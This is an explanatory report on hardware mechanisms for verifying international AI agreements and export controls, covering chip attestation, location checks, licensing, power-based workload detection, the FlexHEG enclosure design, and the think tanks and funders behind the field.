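# Who Builds and Who Funds Hardware for Verifying AI Agreements

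## What hardware verification of AI is, and who works on it

Hardware verification of artificial intelligence means using AI computing equipment, or devices beside it, to check how someone uses that equipment. The equipment is mostly AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia GPUs that do the arithmetic for training a model and for inference, which is running a trained model to answer users. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a change to such a chip, its firmware or nearby equipment that lets someone check or limit what the chip does. Some HEMs need a new chip design. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that others may need only a software update that puts existing security features to a new use.

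Governments have already written AI rules based on how much computation is used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. A United States executive order required developers to report very large training runs until the White House revoked it in January 2025. Both rules relied on the developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking such figures.

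### Why the chips are the point of control

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training it may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a thief who copies the file has the whole model. Data and algorithms are just as easy to copy, but chips are not. Ansari gives three properties that make computing power governable: large training runs consume a lot of electricity in a physical place, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and the operations can be counted.

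The supply also depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips, Nvidia designs them, and ASML and a few others make the factory equipment. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023, so a rule covering only those chips could leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

The comparison with uranium, which people in the field often make, holds only in part. Chips give off no radiation that a border detector could pick up. Computing power is also much more dual-use than fissile material, because the same racks can train a dangerous model or serve a customer helpdesk. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) starts from this difficulty. A count of chips therefore gives an upper limit on what their owner could do, but doesn't show what the owner did.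 In the longer term, large, visible clusters may not be necessary if a newer training method scales. Start-ups have already used it to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

### The basic mechanisms

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its hardware and the software it is running, and anyone with the right public key can check it remotely. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each Nvidia H100, and at start-up the chip accepts only firmware with a valid signature. If an operator has promised to run a particular firmware version, an inspector can request a report, check its signature, and compare the version in it with the promised one. Google already uses a similar system to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres.

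Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. An auditor could use one to test a model for knowledge of weapons design. The developer's weights and the auditor's questions would go in encrypted, and only the score would come out. Ansari judges the version on Nvidia's H100 better suited to jobs on a single GPU than to a frontier training run on thousands, although Nvidia has indicated that later generations will go further. Pure cryptography could in principle do without the special hardware, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

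Location verification uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored only on that chip, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that returns after 4 milliseconds came from no more than 600 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the region. A smuggler gains little by delaying the reply, since a regulator can treat a chip it cannot locate as being in a forbidden country. A private fibre line is a bigger problem. Practical systems estimate distance from typical internet delays, which are well above the physical minimum, so a faster line makes the chip look closer than it is. Extracting the secret key is worse still, because the owner can then load it onto a decoy in a permitted country.

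Offline licensing makes a chip's full performance depend on a digital licence that runs out. A regulator might issue licence number 7 to one chip, good for a fixed number of clock cycles. The chip checks that the licence carries the regulator's signature and the chip's own serial number, and that 7 is higher than the last licence number it accepted. These checks prevent forgery, sharing and reuse. When the cycles run out, the chip slows down or stops. A firmware version would be the quickest to deploy, but a physical attack on one weak point might defeat it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own licence check. Ansari reports a design of 10,000 blocks with under 40,000 transistors each, or about half a percent of an H100. He doubts that so small a block leaves room for defences against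 an attacker who measures its power use or disturbs its voltage.

Training a frontier model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange results at great speed, so some proposals would restrict it by limiting the links between chips. In the "fixed set" proposal, chips in one pod communicate with each other at full bandwidth but with everything outside much more slowly; one version sets the outside limit at 1 gigabyte per second. The operator can still train small models and serve customers. In a more flexible variant, each chip checks the identity of its neighbours, and a regulator can raise or lower the number it may connect to. However, a few compromised devices could bridge pods, and training methods that need less communication make the limits less effective. Similar limits can protect model weights from theft. Copying a 500-gigabyte model takes under a minute over a fast data-centre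 link, but almost six days at 1 megabyte per second.

Unlike all of these, analog sensors do not depend on anything inside the chip. They measure physical traces of the computation, such as current, heat or radio emissions, and the verifier can own the sensors. The operator controls the software that reads the chip's built-in power counters, and so could replay earlier, innocent readings while running something else. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from seventeen open-weight models and twenty-five non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They also tried to disguise workloads. The most effective disguise mixed small weight updates into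 ordinary inference, and a classifier trained on the other disguises but not this one detected it 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when the weights change raised that to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, and all the data come from a single chip.

A treaty inspector would more likely get a meter on a building's electricity supply than a probe on every circuit board. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested such a meter in simulation. Large training runs alternate between heavy computation and communication about once a second, which leaves a faint rhythm in the power draw that a meter sampling twice a second can detect. When the operator made no effort to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator who varied the work in each step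 to an extreme degree could hide up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small-scale tests, disguised runs needed 93 to 267% more computing power to reach the same result. These results are encouraging for a cheap device, but they rest on synthetic traces, and any other load with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

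Secure enclosures protect the rest of the verification hardware. A tamper-resistant enclosure makes an attack difficult, a tamper-evident one leaves marks that an inspector can find, and a tamper-respondent one reacts to the attack. For example, an enclosure can be lined with a fine electrical mesh whose resistance changes when someone drills through it, triggering a circuit inside to erase the key that the GPU needs to start. Banks and governments have long bought small devices of this kind. Enclosing AI accelerators is harder because each draws hundreds of watts, so the enclosure must release heat without leaving an opening for a probe. In a cluster of thousands, even rare false alarms would interrupt training. FlexHEG, a proposed design that several later cases draw on, encloses both the accelerator and an auditable processor that checks the accelerator's activity against agreed rules.

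### Three buyers

The most immediate buyers are export-control enforcers. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, smugglers evade the restrictions, and officials want to know whether chips sold to a third country are still there. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats this as the promising near-term use and leaves international agreements for later. Location checks and licences suit this use well because enforcers need to know which country a chip is in but don't need to know what it computes.

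The second market is companies that want to protect their model weights from spies and dishonest employees. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives an idea of the strictest protection: accelerators that run only authorised, signed code, and data that stays encrypted until it is inside the accelerator. These companies can pay for the protection themselves, and they want it to work.

Governments that might one day sign an agreement to limit AI development would each need to verify what rivals do with their chips without revealing their own secrets. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that FlexHEG's most distinctive advantages lie in this setting. Chips would be only part of the verification system. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), seven call for on-site inspectors. Four call for both on-chip verification and off-chip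 devices, and the other four call for neither.

Money from the first two buyers sometimes helps the third, because some of the parts they need are identical. A heat-tolerant enclosure, for example, is useful to all three. Nvidia has already put encryption circuits on the H100's connection to the host computer. If it adds them to the fast links between GPUs to protect model weights, the same circuits could enforce a limit on cluster size, because whoever hands out the keys decides which chips can communicate.

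A company that buys confidential computing wants it to hold against outsiders, but under a treaty the suspect is the owner of the data centre, who has years of private access to the hardware and help from a state laboratory. Commercial products rarely face such an attacker. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes current trusted execution environments as insecure against physical attack and dependent on an honest manufacturer.

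Trust in the manufacturer is a separate obstacle. An American export official can rely on keys that Nvidia put into the chip, but a Chinese treaty negotiator presumably cannot. The negotiator's engineers could not rule out tampering by taking a sample apart, either. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found no single technique that gives sufficient protection against tampering in design and fabrication. Licences that need signatures from several governments would spread the power to switch chips off, but they would not show that the chip is free of a hidden back door. This is the strongest reason to separately fund devices outside the chip, which both sides can build and inspect.

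Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms reaches a similar conclusion. He lists attestation through trusted execution environments among the best tools for domestic regulation and for industry's own commitments. His core list for a multilateral treaty includes physical inspection and supply-chain controls, which exist at least in part. It also includes on-chip metering of operations, cryptographic proof of training, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches, which all still need research. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so they would not reflect classified progress. If no trustworthy mechanism is ready when governments want an agreement, the fallbacks are crude. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, chips that stay switched off while a rival's inspectors watch.

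A treaty has to cover chips already in use, which favours retrofits, whereas an exporter can require a feature on next year's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it would take perhaps one to two years to develop a location device that sits alongside the chip and, if inspectors can find the existing chips, another year to produce the device and fit it to them.

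### How determined the cheater is

How strong a device must be depends on who might attack it and how much they mind getting caught. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, turns these into three kinds of adversary in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. Minimal adversaries, such as typical private companies, do not look for ways to break the rules. Covert adversaries cheat if they expect to get away with it. Overt adversaries (Longview's example is a rival state) cheat with little concern for discovery.

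Longview believes that ordinary methods are enough against minimal adversaries and that no HEM is likely to stop overt ones. It funds work against covert adversaries, because a good chance of detection can deter them. On this view, a casing only has to make a break-in visible to an inspector who visits occasionally, or costly enough that complying looks better.

A treaty partner is usually a rival state too, and it can be either a covert or an overt adversary. A government that has signed an agreement behaves as a covert adversary while it wants to keep the benefits. If it decides to leave, it becomes an overt one, and the hardware can then at most give the other parties early warning. Ansari instead sorts attackers by resources, into commercial, non-state and national. His conclusion is close to Longview's, with a standard of tamper evidence for states similar to the one in nuclear inspections.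 His main worry about states is a back door put in at the factory, because attacks on individual chips do not scale to thousands of them.

### The kinds of actor

Few of the people in this field work for any of the three buyers.

- Think tanks such as CNAS and RAND write the proposals and threat models from which the engineers start.
- Philanthropies, Longview among them, pay for prototypes and security tests that no customer has ordered.
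- Small engineering firms build enclosures, sensors and test equipment; one of them, Amodo Design, provided the H200 that Gargiulo and Kulp measured.
- University laboratories study how to break chips and how to harden them.
- State agencies commission research, as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) did with the FlexHEG reports.
- Nuclear weapons laboratories know from arms control how to measure an object that its owner will not show.
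- Chip companies hold the designs, the firmware and the signing keys, and AI companies run many of the data centres where any device would have to work.

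## The think-tank reports that set the agenda

Many of the devices that engineers are now building for AI verification were first proposed in a few policy papers from 2023 to 2025. The same people recur in these papers, as do a handful of institutes: RAND, CNAS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The first paper was a university researcher's attempt to work out what an inspector would have to do.

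### Shavit's inspection scheme

Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University wanted an inspector to be able to establish that nobody had used a large stock of chips for a forbidden training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed three measures. (Chinchilla is the name of a language model.)

- Firmware on each AI chip pauses it at random moments, copies the model weights in its memory, and stores a hash of them, which is a short digital fingerprint.
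- The chip's owner keeps a "training transcript" of every run, with the settings, the data in order, and intermediate copies of the model.
- Governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors then pick chips at random. They visit the data centre or have the servers shipped to a neutral site. There they check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. The owner must produce a transcript that leads to each hash. Refusing counts against the owner, as it would in a financial audit.

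Inspectors need to catch only one chip from each forbidden run. In simplified form, the chance of missing the run is (1 − *qw*)ⁿ, where *q* is the share of the owner's chips that worked on it, *w* is the chance that such a chip saved a snapshot, and *n* is the number of chips inspected. A run of about 10²⁵ operations would occupy 314 Nvidia H100s for a year, so if the owner has 100,000 chips, *q* is 0.3%. With one snapshot every ten days on average, *w* is 95% over a month. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would then give a 90% chance of detection. A run the size of GPT-3, about thirty times smaller, would take about 24,300 inspections. To detect 10²⁵-operation runs hidden anywhere among ten million future chips, he estimates that 232 inspectors would be needed, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Snapshots from before a run crosses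 the legal limit are not evidence of a violation, so his guarantee covers only runs at least twice that limit.

Checking the transcripts is harder. Repeating a training run would take as much computing power as the original, so the inspector would rerun a few stretches between saved copies and see whether the results roughly match. Other researchers had devised this method, called proof of learning, to settle who owns a model, and by 2023 published attacks had fooled it. Shavit's inspector faces a stronger forger, who has the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power than the original run took. He calls a protocol *J*-efficient if the inspector can run it within time *J*, and *F*-hard if nobody can, in less than time *F*, produce a fake that passes more often than an agreed limit. He left the search for a provably secure protocol to others.

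One partial defence is to make the chip record a hash of the settings and data before training starts, when nobody can know which weights a snapshot will capture. This is difficult in online reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist until training is under way. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay exempt. Three years later, Gargiulo and Kulp built a classifier that uses power traces to address this problem.

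### Licences, bandwidth limits and location

CNAS released *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, in January 2024 in collaboration with IAPS. The report proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, its operating licence was valid. The report recommends starting with firmware updates on exported chips, then making tampering visible, and only later trying to make it impossible. It estimates that leading chip companies could do the work in 18 months to four years, and identifies physical security as the main technical challenge.

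CNAS also proposed ways to fund this work. The Commerce Department would promise chip companies future access to export markets if they built in specified security features, which would cost the Treasury nothing. For work outside those companies, the US standards agency NIST would coordinate money from bodies such as the defence research agency DARPA. CNAS gave tamper-proof enclosures as an example of work for outside laboratories, and suggested a public prize for finding security holes in existing chips. Small firms can build and test an enclosure without a chipmaker's cooperation, which probably helps explain why so much of the later work is on enclosures.

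RAND's 2024 working paper on hardware-enabled governance, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, gave engineers two more specific targets: offline licensing and the "fixed set" limit on bandwidth between chips. Others soon took up both. In April 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* set out a minimal licensing design that a firmware update could deliver. It estimated that existing chips could support the design within a year if they already had certain fairly common security features. IAPS borrowed the bandwidth limit as a milder penalty for a chip whose owner could not show where it was.

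That idea appears in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, which compares three ways of locating a chip. Satellite positioning is precise to a few metres in good conditions, but equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal. Positioning based on nearby phone masts and wifi routers is also easy to manipulate. Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers locates it only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but is much harder to fake.

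Brass and Aarne argued that this precision is enough for export control. Finding a chip anywhere in the world is an unsolved problem, but an enforcement officer only has to confirm that a chip is outside a forbidden country, which is easier. They illustrated this with real internet delay data for Japan and China. They recommended adding the feature as soon as possible and estimated that it would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They left engineers to work out where to put the trusted servers and how to deal with private fibre lines.

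The cost estimate now looks low. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The larger figure assumes servers near major data centres around the world. A demonstration on H100s avoided the expense by using Google's existing servers. Even $12.5 million a year is small next to the value of the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the technique as highly effective, on a par with on-site inspection, and much less intrusive, but classes it as "novel" and inspection as "established".

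### Six layers for a treaty

RAND returned to the subject with *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and was published before formal peer review. It splits the problem into two questions. The first is whether the declared uses of AI chips are what the owner claims and comply with the rules. The second is whether there are any undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres.

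They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle answer both questions alone. Three need hardware, and the other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. These need little new technology, but whistleblowing and interviews work only if enough people know about a violation and some of them report it or lie unconvincingly about it.

| Layer | How it would work | What engineers still have to produce |
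|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The chip records traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Open, well-tested designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, and a way to check a finished chip against its design |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | The taps, small computing clusters that both sides trust, and a method of showing from the traffic that only the declared work ran |
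| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total work done, and a trusted cluster reruns samples of the declared work | Sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and good models of how much power each job should draw |

The sensor layer works like a financial audit. If the power readings imply 100 units of computation and the verified jobs add up to only 70, the owner has to explain the other 30. For this to work, the inspector has to know quite precisely how efficiently each job should run.

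For the on-chip layer, Baker and colleagues suggest destroying a random sample of chips, stripping them layer by layer and comparing electron-microscope images with the claimed design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so they would save time by examining different layers on different copies. A chip that matches its design could still have a back door in the design itself, which would need a separate check. They expect that a determined state could get around all three hardware layers until there is substantial progress on the listed problems. They want pilot programmes, followed by expert attempts to break the devices, before mass production.

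Engineers have started to use this framework. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, divides the problem into numbered subgoals that match the framework's and addresses two of them. It proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that taps a cluster's network traffic and records it for later checking. The device is still a schematic design, so most of the work in the table's second row remains to be done.

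### Wider agreements

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together a much larger group. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) has more than two dozen authors, including Aarne from IAPS, Aaron Scher from MIRI, and Yanliang Pan from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who has experience in the nuclear field. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development, and its technical governance team wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

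Later proposals would restrict much more than Shavit's. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers rules under which monitored chips may run existing models but not train large new ones. The paper acknowledges that this would not stop people from developing new algorithms and using them in secret data centres, though it would keep those algorithms out of the largest known ones. It also considers a ban on using AI models to do forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster and use software to classify users' prompts and the models' answers. Shavit designed his scheme to keep models and data confidential and to leave small users alone. Classifying prompts and answers would be much more intrusive and would need stronger privacy technology than anything in his paper.

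### Inference-only chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper in which they proposed building limits on AI training into new chips. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at Berkeley, explained the proposal to the science magazine Nautilus. Factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict operations that training needs. The pause on training would last about ten years. The chips could also refuse to run any model that had not passed safety tests.

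The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause but do not trust each other. It relies on the small number of suppliers to control new production. Existing chips are a separate problem because they could still train models while factories switched over. Fithian would register them using the sales and tax records that expensive equipment leaves, then verify that their owners were not training models with them. He acknowledges that the tools for this are still in development. Holliday named political willingness as the hardest part of the plan.

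Fithian's strongest point is about scale. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. By Shavit's formula, about 240 random inspections during a run that size would give a 90% chance of catching it among ten million chips, but only if every chip carries Shavit's firmware and inspectors know where all ten million are. Smaller runs are harder to find, and a country might settle for one if everyone else had stopped.

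Engineers would have to design a chip that runs models well but that a state laboratory could not adapt for training. An inspector would also need to confirm that each finished chip matched the approved design, the same factory problem that Baker and colleagues face. Even if the design worked, researchers could use existing models to look for better training methods to apply once the pause ended.

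### A small circle

In 2023 Shavit thanked Tim Fist, Lennart Heim, Mauricio Baker and Miles Brundage for comments on his paper. Ten months later Fist co-wrote the CNAS report. The other three co-wrote RAND's 2025 paper, whose acknowledgements include Shavit, Aarne, Brass and Scher. Aarne, who had worked on compute governance at Rethink Priorities before joining IAPS, co-wrote the CNAS, IAPS and Oxford reports and one of the FlexHEG reports. Kulp co-wrote both RAND papers and the survey by O'Gara and colleagues, and he helped measure the H200.

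People also move between the institutes. Tao Burga was an IAPS fellow when he co-wrote CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). IAPS's *Compute Policy* page now lists him at the Institute for Progress, which has its own plan for a verification consortium. There are fewer links with government, but Diego Duchi, who oversees compute governance at IAPS, was previously head of AI policy at the British Treasury.

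The funding overlaps too. Shavit's paper names no funder. Baker and colleagues report that RAND's centre paid for their work from its operating income and from gifts made or recommended by donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn and Longview. Longview also pays for hardware prototypes. The RAND paper recommends that philanthropists, among others, fund more research, so its donors helped pay for advice aimed at funders like themselves. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

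A critic could reasonably conclude that a few like-minded people with the same donors decided what the field should build. Even without dictating findings, donors can favour researchers who already share their view of AI risk, which probably affects which questions get asked. The authors mostly work at American and British institutes, although a treaty would need to satisfy Chinese engineers as well. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 comparison of treaty mechanisms, explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could make an agreement fail even if every device worked.

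One reply is that hardly anyone else was working on the problem. Many of the computer-security experts Baker interviewed said the scenario differed from the threats they usually study. They normally trust someone in the chain, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider, but under a treaty all of them may be working together for the government being inspected. Companies had little reason to pay for research on this scenario.

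Outsiders can also test the technical claims, regardless of who funded the work. Academics broke early versions of proof of learning, and anyone with the right equipment can try to open an enclosure or fake a chip's location. The papers helped by listing their unsolved problems. They also disagree about which hardware to trust. CNAS builds its plan around a module inside the chip, while Baker and colleagues want external devices as well, in case the chip is compromised.

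This reply is convincing on whether the proposed devices could work, but less so on whether the circle chose the right things to build. The parts of the agenda that have attracted philanthropic money are enclosures and sensors, which donors can commission from small firms. CNAS itself expected the companies that make AI chips to do the large majority of the research and development.

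## The grant rounds of 2024 and 2025 and the FlexHEG design

Donors could commission enclosures and sensors from small firms partly because one proposed design called for both. That design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), began as a concept of David Dalrymple, a researcher known as "davidad". Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) turned it into a concrete proposal in an interim report of August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Its four authors included Dalrymple and Nora Ammann of ARIA, the British research agency, and Onni Aarne of IAPS. A short memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), called for a consolidated research effort and predicted that such an effort could demonstrate "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. Both documents are on the website of Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher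 who founded the Mila institute in Montreal.

ARIA then commissioned a fuller account in three parts, all dated April 2025. The same four people wrote the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and the third part, by Aarne and Petrie, covers the international uses. ARIA was therefore paying for work on an idea that came from its own staff.

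### What the guarantee processor sees and checks

A FlexHEG unit holds an accelerator, all of its memory and a guarantee processor inside one secure enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside. In the version Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data and instructions pass through a component called an interlock, where the guarantee processor can read them, including the programs sent to the accelerator, the training data, and the results from other accelerators. The guarantee processor may also read the accelerator's memory, performance counters and power draw. Since the accelerator has no other connection, the owner cannot easily present one job to the guarantee processor while running another.

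The interlock has to keep up with the chip's data traffic. An Nvidia H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, 900 gigabytes a second to other GPUs, and 128 gigabytes a second to its host computer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own. An interlock on the link to the host would need by far the least computing power, but it would miss data sent over the fast links between GPUs, so the enclosure would have to hold a whole group of linked GPUs.

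Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators, so the units need a way to recognise each other. The operator first declares which accelerators will communicate. Each guarantee processor looks up its partners' public keys, generates a key for its own outgoing data, and sends them that key in encrypted form. Accelerators outside the group receive only unreadable data. In one variant, an outside governance body must approve the list of accelerators before handing over the public keys, and can limit the size of the cluster. For speed, each unit uses a single key for all its partners, so an attacker who breaks into one unit could read what its partners send it or forge messages from them.

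Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to check a rule once the guarantee processor has the data. The simplest is to keep logs for an auditor, as Shavit proposed, but the auditor then learns a great deal about the developer's work. The guarantee processor could instead classify a job from its power use, clock cycles and communication patterns. But a classifier makes mistakes, and a cheater who can test jobs against it can adjust a forbidden one until it passes. Or the accelerator could accept work only through a restricted programming framework that offers no way to write a forbidden job.

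Under the most ambitious method, the developer declares every operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or sending a block of data to another chip. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample and compares the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, enough to repeat the work of one of the GPU's 192 cores. If it checked one operation in 192 at random, a cheater who falsified 1,000 operations would escape with probability (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that the cheater cannot predict the sample and that the guarantee processor has the true inputs. At 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, a run on 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of declarations every second. That is too much for each unit to keep a full copy, so the units would have to share the analysis.

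### One rule worked through: a cap on training compute

Suppose several governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that cap in about twelve days. No single accelerator performs more than a tiny share of the total, so each unit needs to know what all the others have contributed. Petrie and Aarne propose this procedure:

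1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. The interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its count of operations to zero.
3. Whenever the interlock sends data to another accelerator, it attaches its log, which lists every accelerator that could have influenced the data and how many operations each had performed.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log. Where an accelerator is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

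If *L*(*s*) is the count a unit holds for source *s*, and a message arrives with count *M*(*s*), the unit replaces *L*(*s*) with max(*L*(*s*), *M*(*s*)). The compute behind its data is the sum of *L*(*s*) over all sources. In the interim report, the guarantee processor blocks any step that would combine results whose total compute exceeds the cap. Trusted developers could get a licence for a higher limit.

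The log has to list sources separately because data goes back and forth, and a single running total would count some operations twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct 3,000. An entry takes roughly 28 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators already exchange.

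A cheater could still take a half-trained model out of the cluster and bring it back as "training data" with its operation count at zero. Petrie and Aarne offer two defences. The interlock could record a hash of everything that comes in, and an auditor would later have to confirm that the data with that hash was, for example, text written by people. Or the interlock could accept only data whose hash an auditor or a public blockchain had recorded at least three months before. A developer who wanted 10²⁷ operations would then have to split the run into ten stages and wait before each new one, which they estimate would take at least 30 months in total. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop someone from combining several smaller runs at the same time, because accelerators working on one model need to exchange results constantly.

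When training ends, the guarantee processor signs a certificate. The certificate can show a foreign inspector that the model with a given hash took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without revealing anything else in the log.

The procedure assumes that each interlock has a correct count for its own accelerator, and getting that count is probably the hardest part. Using the accelerator's own performance counters means trusting its maker. Power readings are harder to fake but give only an approximate count. The log also omits work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training examples. Auditors would need to sample developers' enormous datasets and judge where the data came from.

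### What happens when someone opens the enclosure

The enclosure has a mesh that reacts to drilling and sensors for lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden changes of temperature. A battery keeps them running when someone unplugs the unit. If they detect an attack, a circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the private key used to sign the unit's claims. This circuit is independent of the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

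The accelerator then still works, but its owner can no longer use it to prove anything. That is enough for an agreement that relies on inspectors. Units could also send a regular "all OK" signal, and inspectors would visit any that stopped.

If the agreement restricts what the accelerator may do in future, the tamper response has to destroy it, since the owner could otherwise use it without supervision. Petrie and Aarne list three ways:

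- Charged capacitors send a damaging voltage into the chip. This needs no change to the accelerator and so suits a retrofit.
- Thousands or millions of one-time switches, built into the chip, change state permanently and stop its circuits from working. The chip's designer has to include them from the start.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns fast and very hot, destroys part of the chip. This is the most experimental option.

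The memo adds a fail-safe circuit to the nanothermite. The circuit prevents ignition only while it has power, so cutting the power destroys the chip. A flat battery or any false alarm would also destroy an expensive accelerator.

The other difficulty is heat, since Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. The interim report calculates how hot an older 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres would get if its heat had to pass through 2 centimetres of solid copper. The temperature difference across the copper is the heat flow per unit area times the thickness, divided by copper's conductivity: (700 / 0.00082) × 0.02 / 401, or about 42°C. With the outside at 20°C, the chip would run at an acceptable 62°C. Other proposals put the liquid cooling inside the enclosure and pass the heat through an exchanger in the wall, or blow air through a metal foam that has no straight path for a probe.

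An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around a single chip, because it does not have to fit each accelerator closely. But GPUs fail often, so technicians would have to open the rack or leave the broken ones inside. An attacker who got into a rack would also gain dozens of GPUs at once.

Banks' security modules are a precedent for FlexHEG, but not a reassuring one. In April 2025 four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, had the top physical-security rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. In August 2024 Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple thought it unclear whether a state could break the best enclosures. Eight months later Petrie and Aarne wrote that states probably can, at an unknown cost per device. Because FlexHEG is meant to resist states, it depends on making each break-in too expensive to repeat on thousands of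 accelerators. No published test has measured that cost.

### Rule changes and open designs

Rules about AI will go out of date, so the guarantee processor accepts new ones. It installs an update only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it, for example five of seven governments. Major changes could need more signatures than small adjustments. Each unit would have to install a new update about every three months, or the guarantee processor would stop the accelerator.

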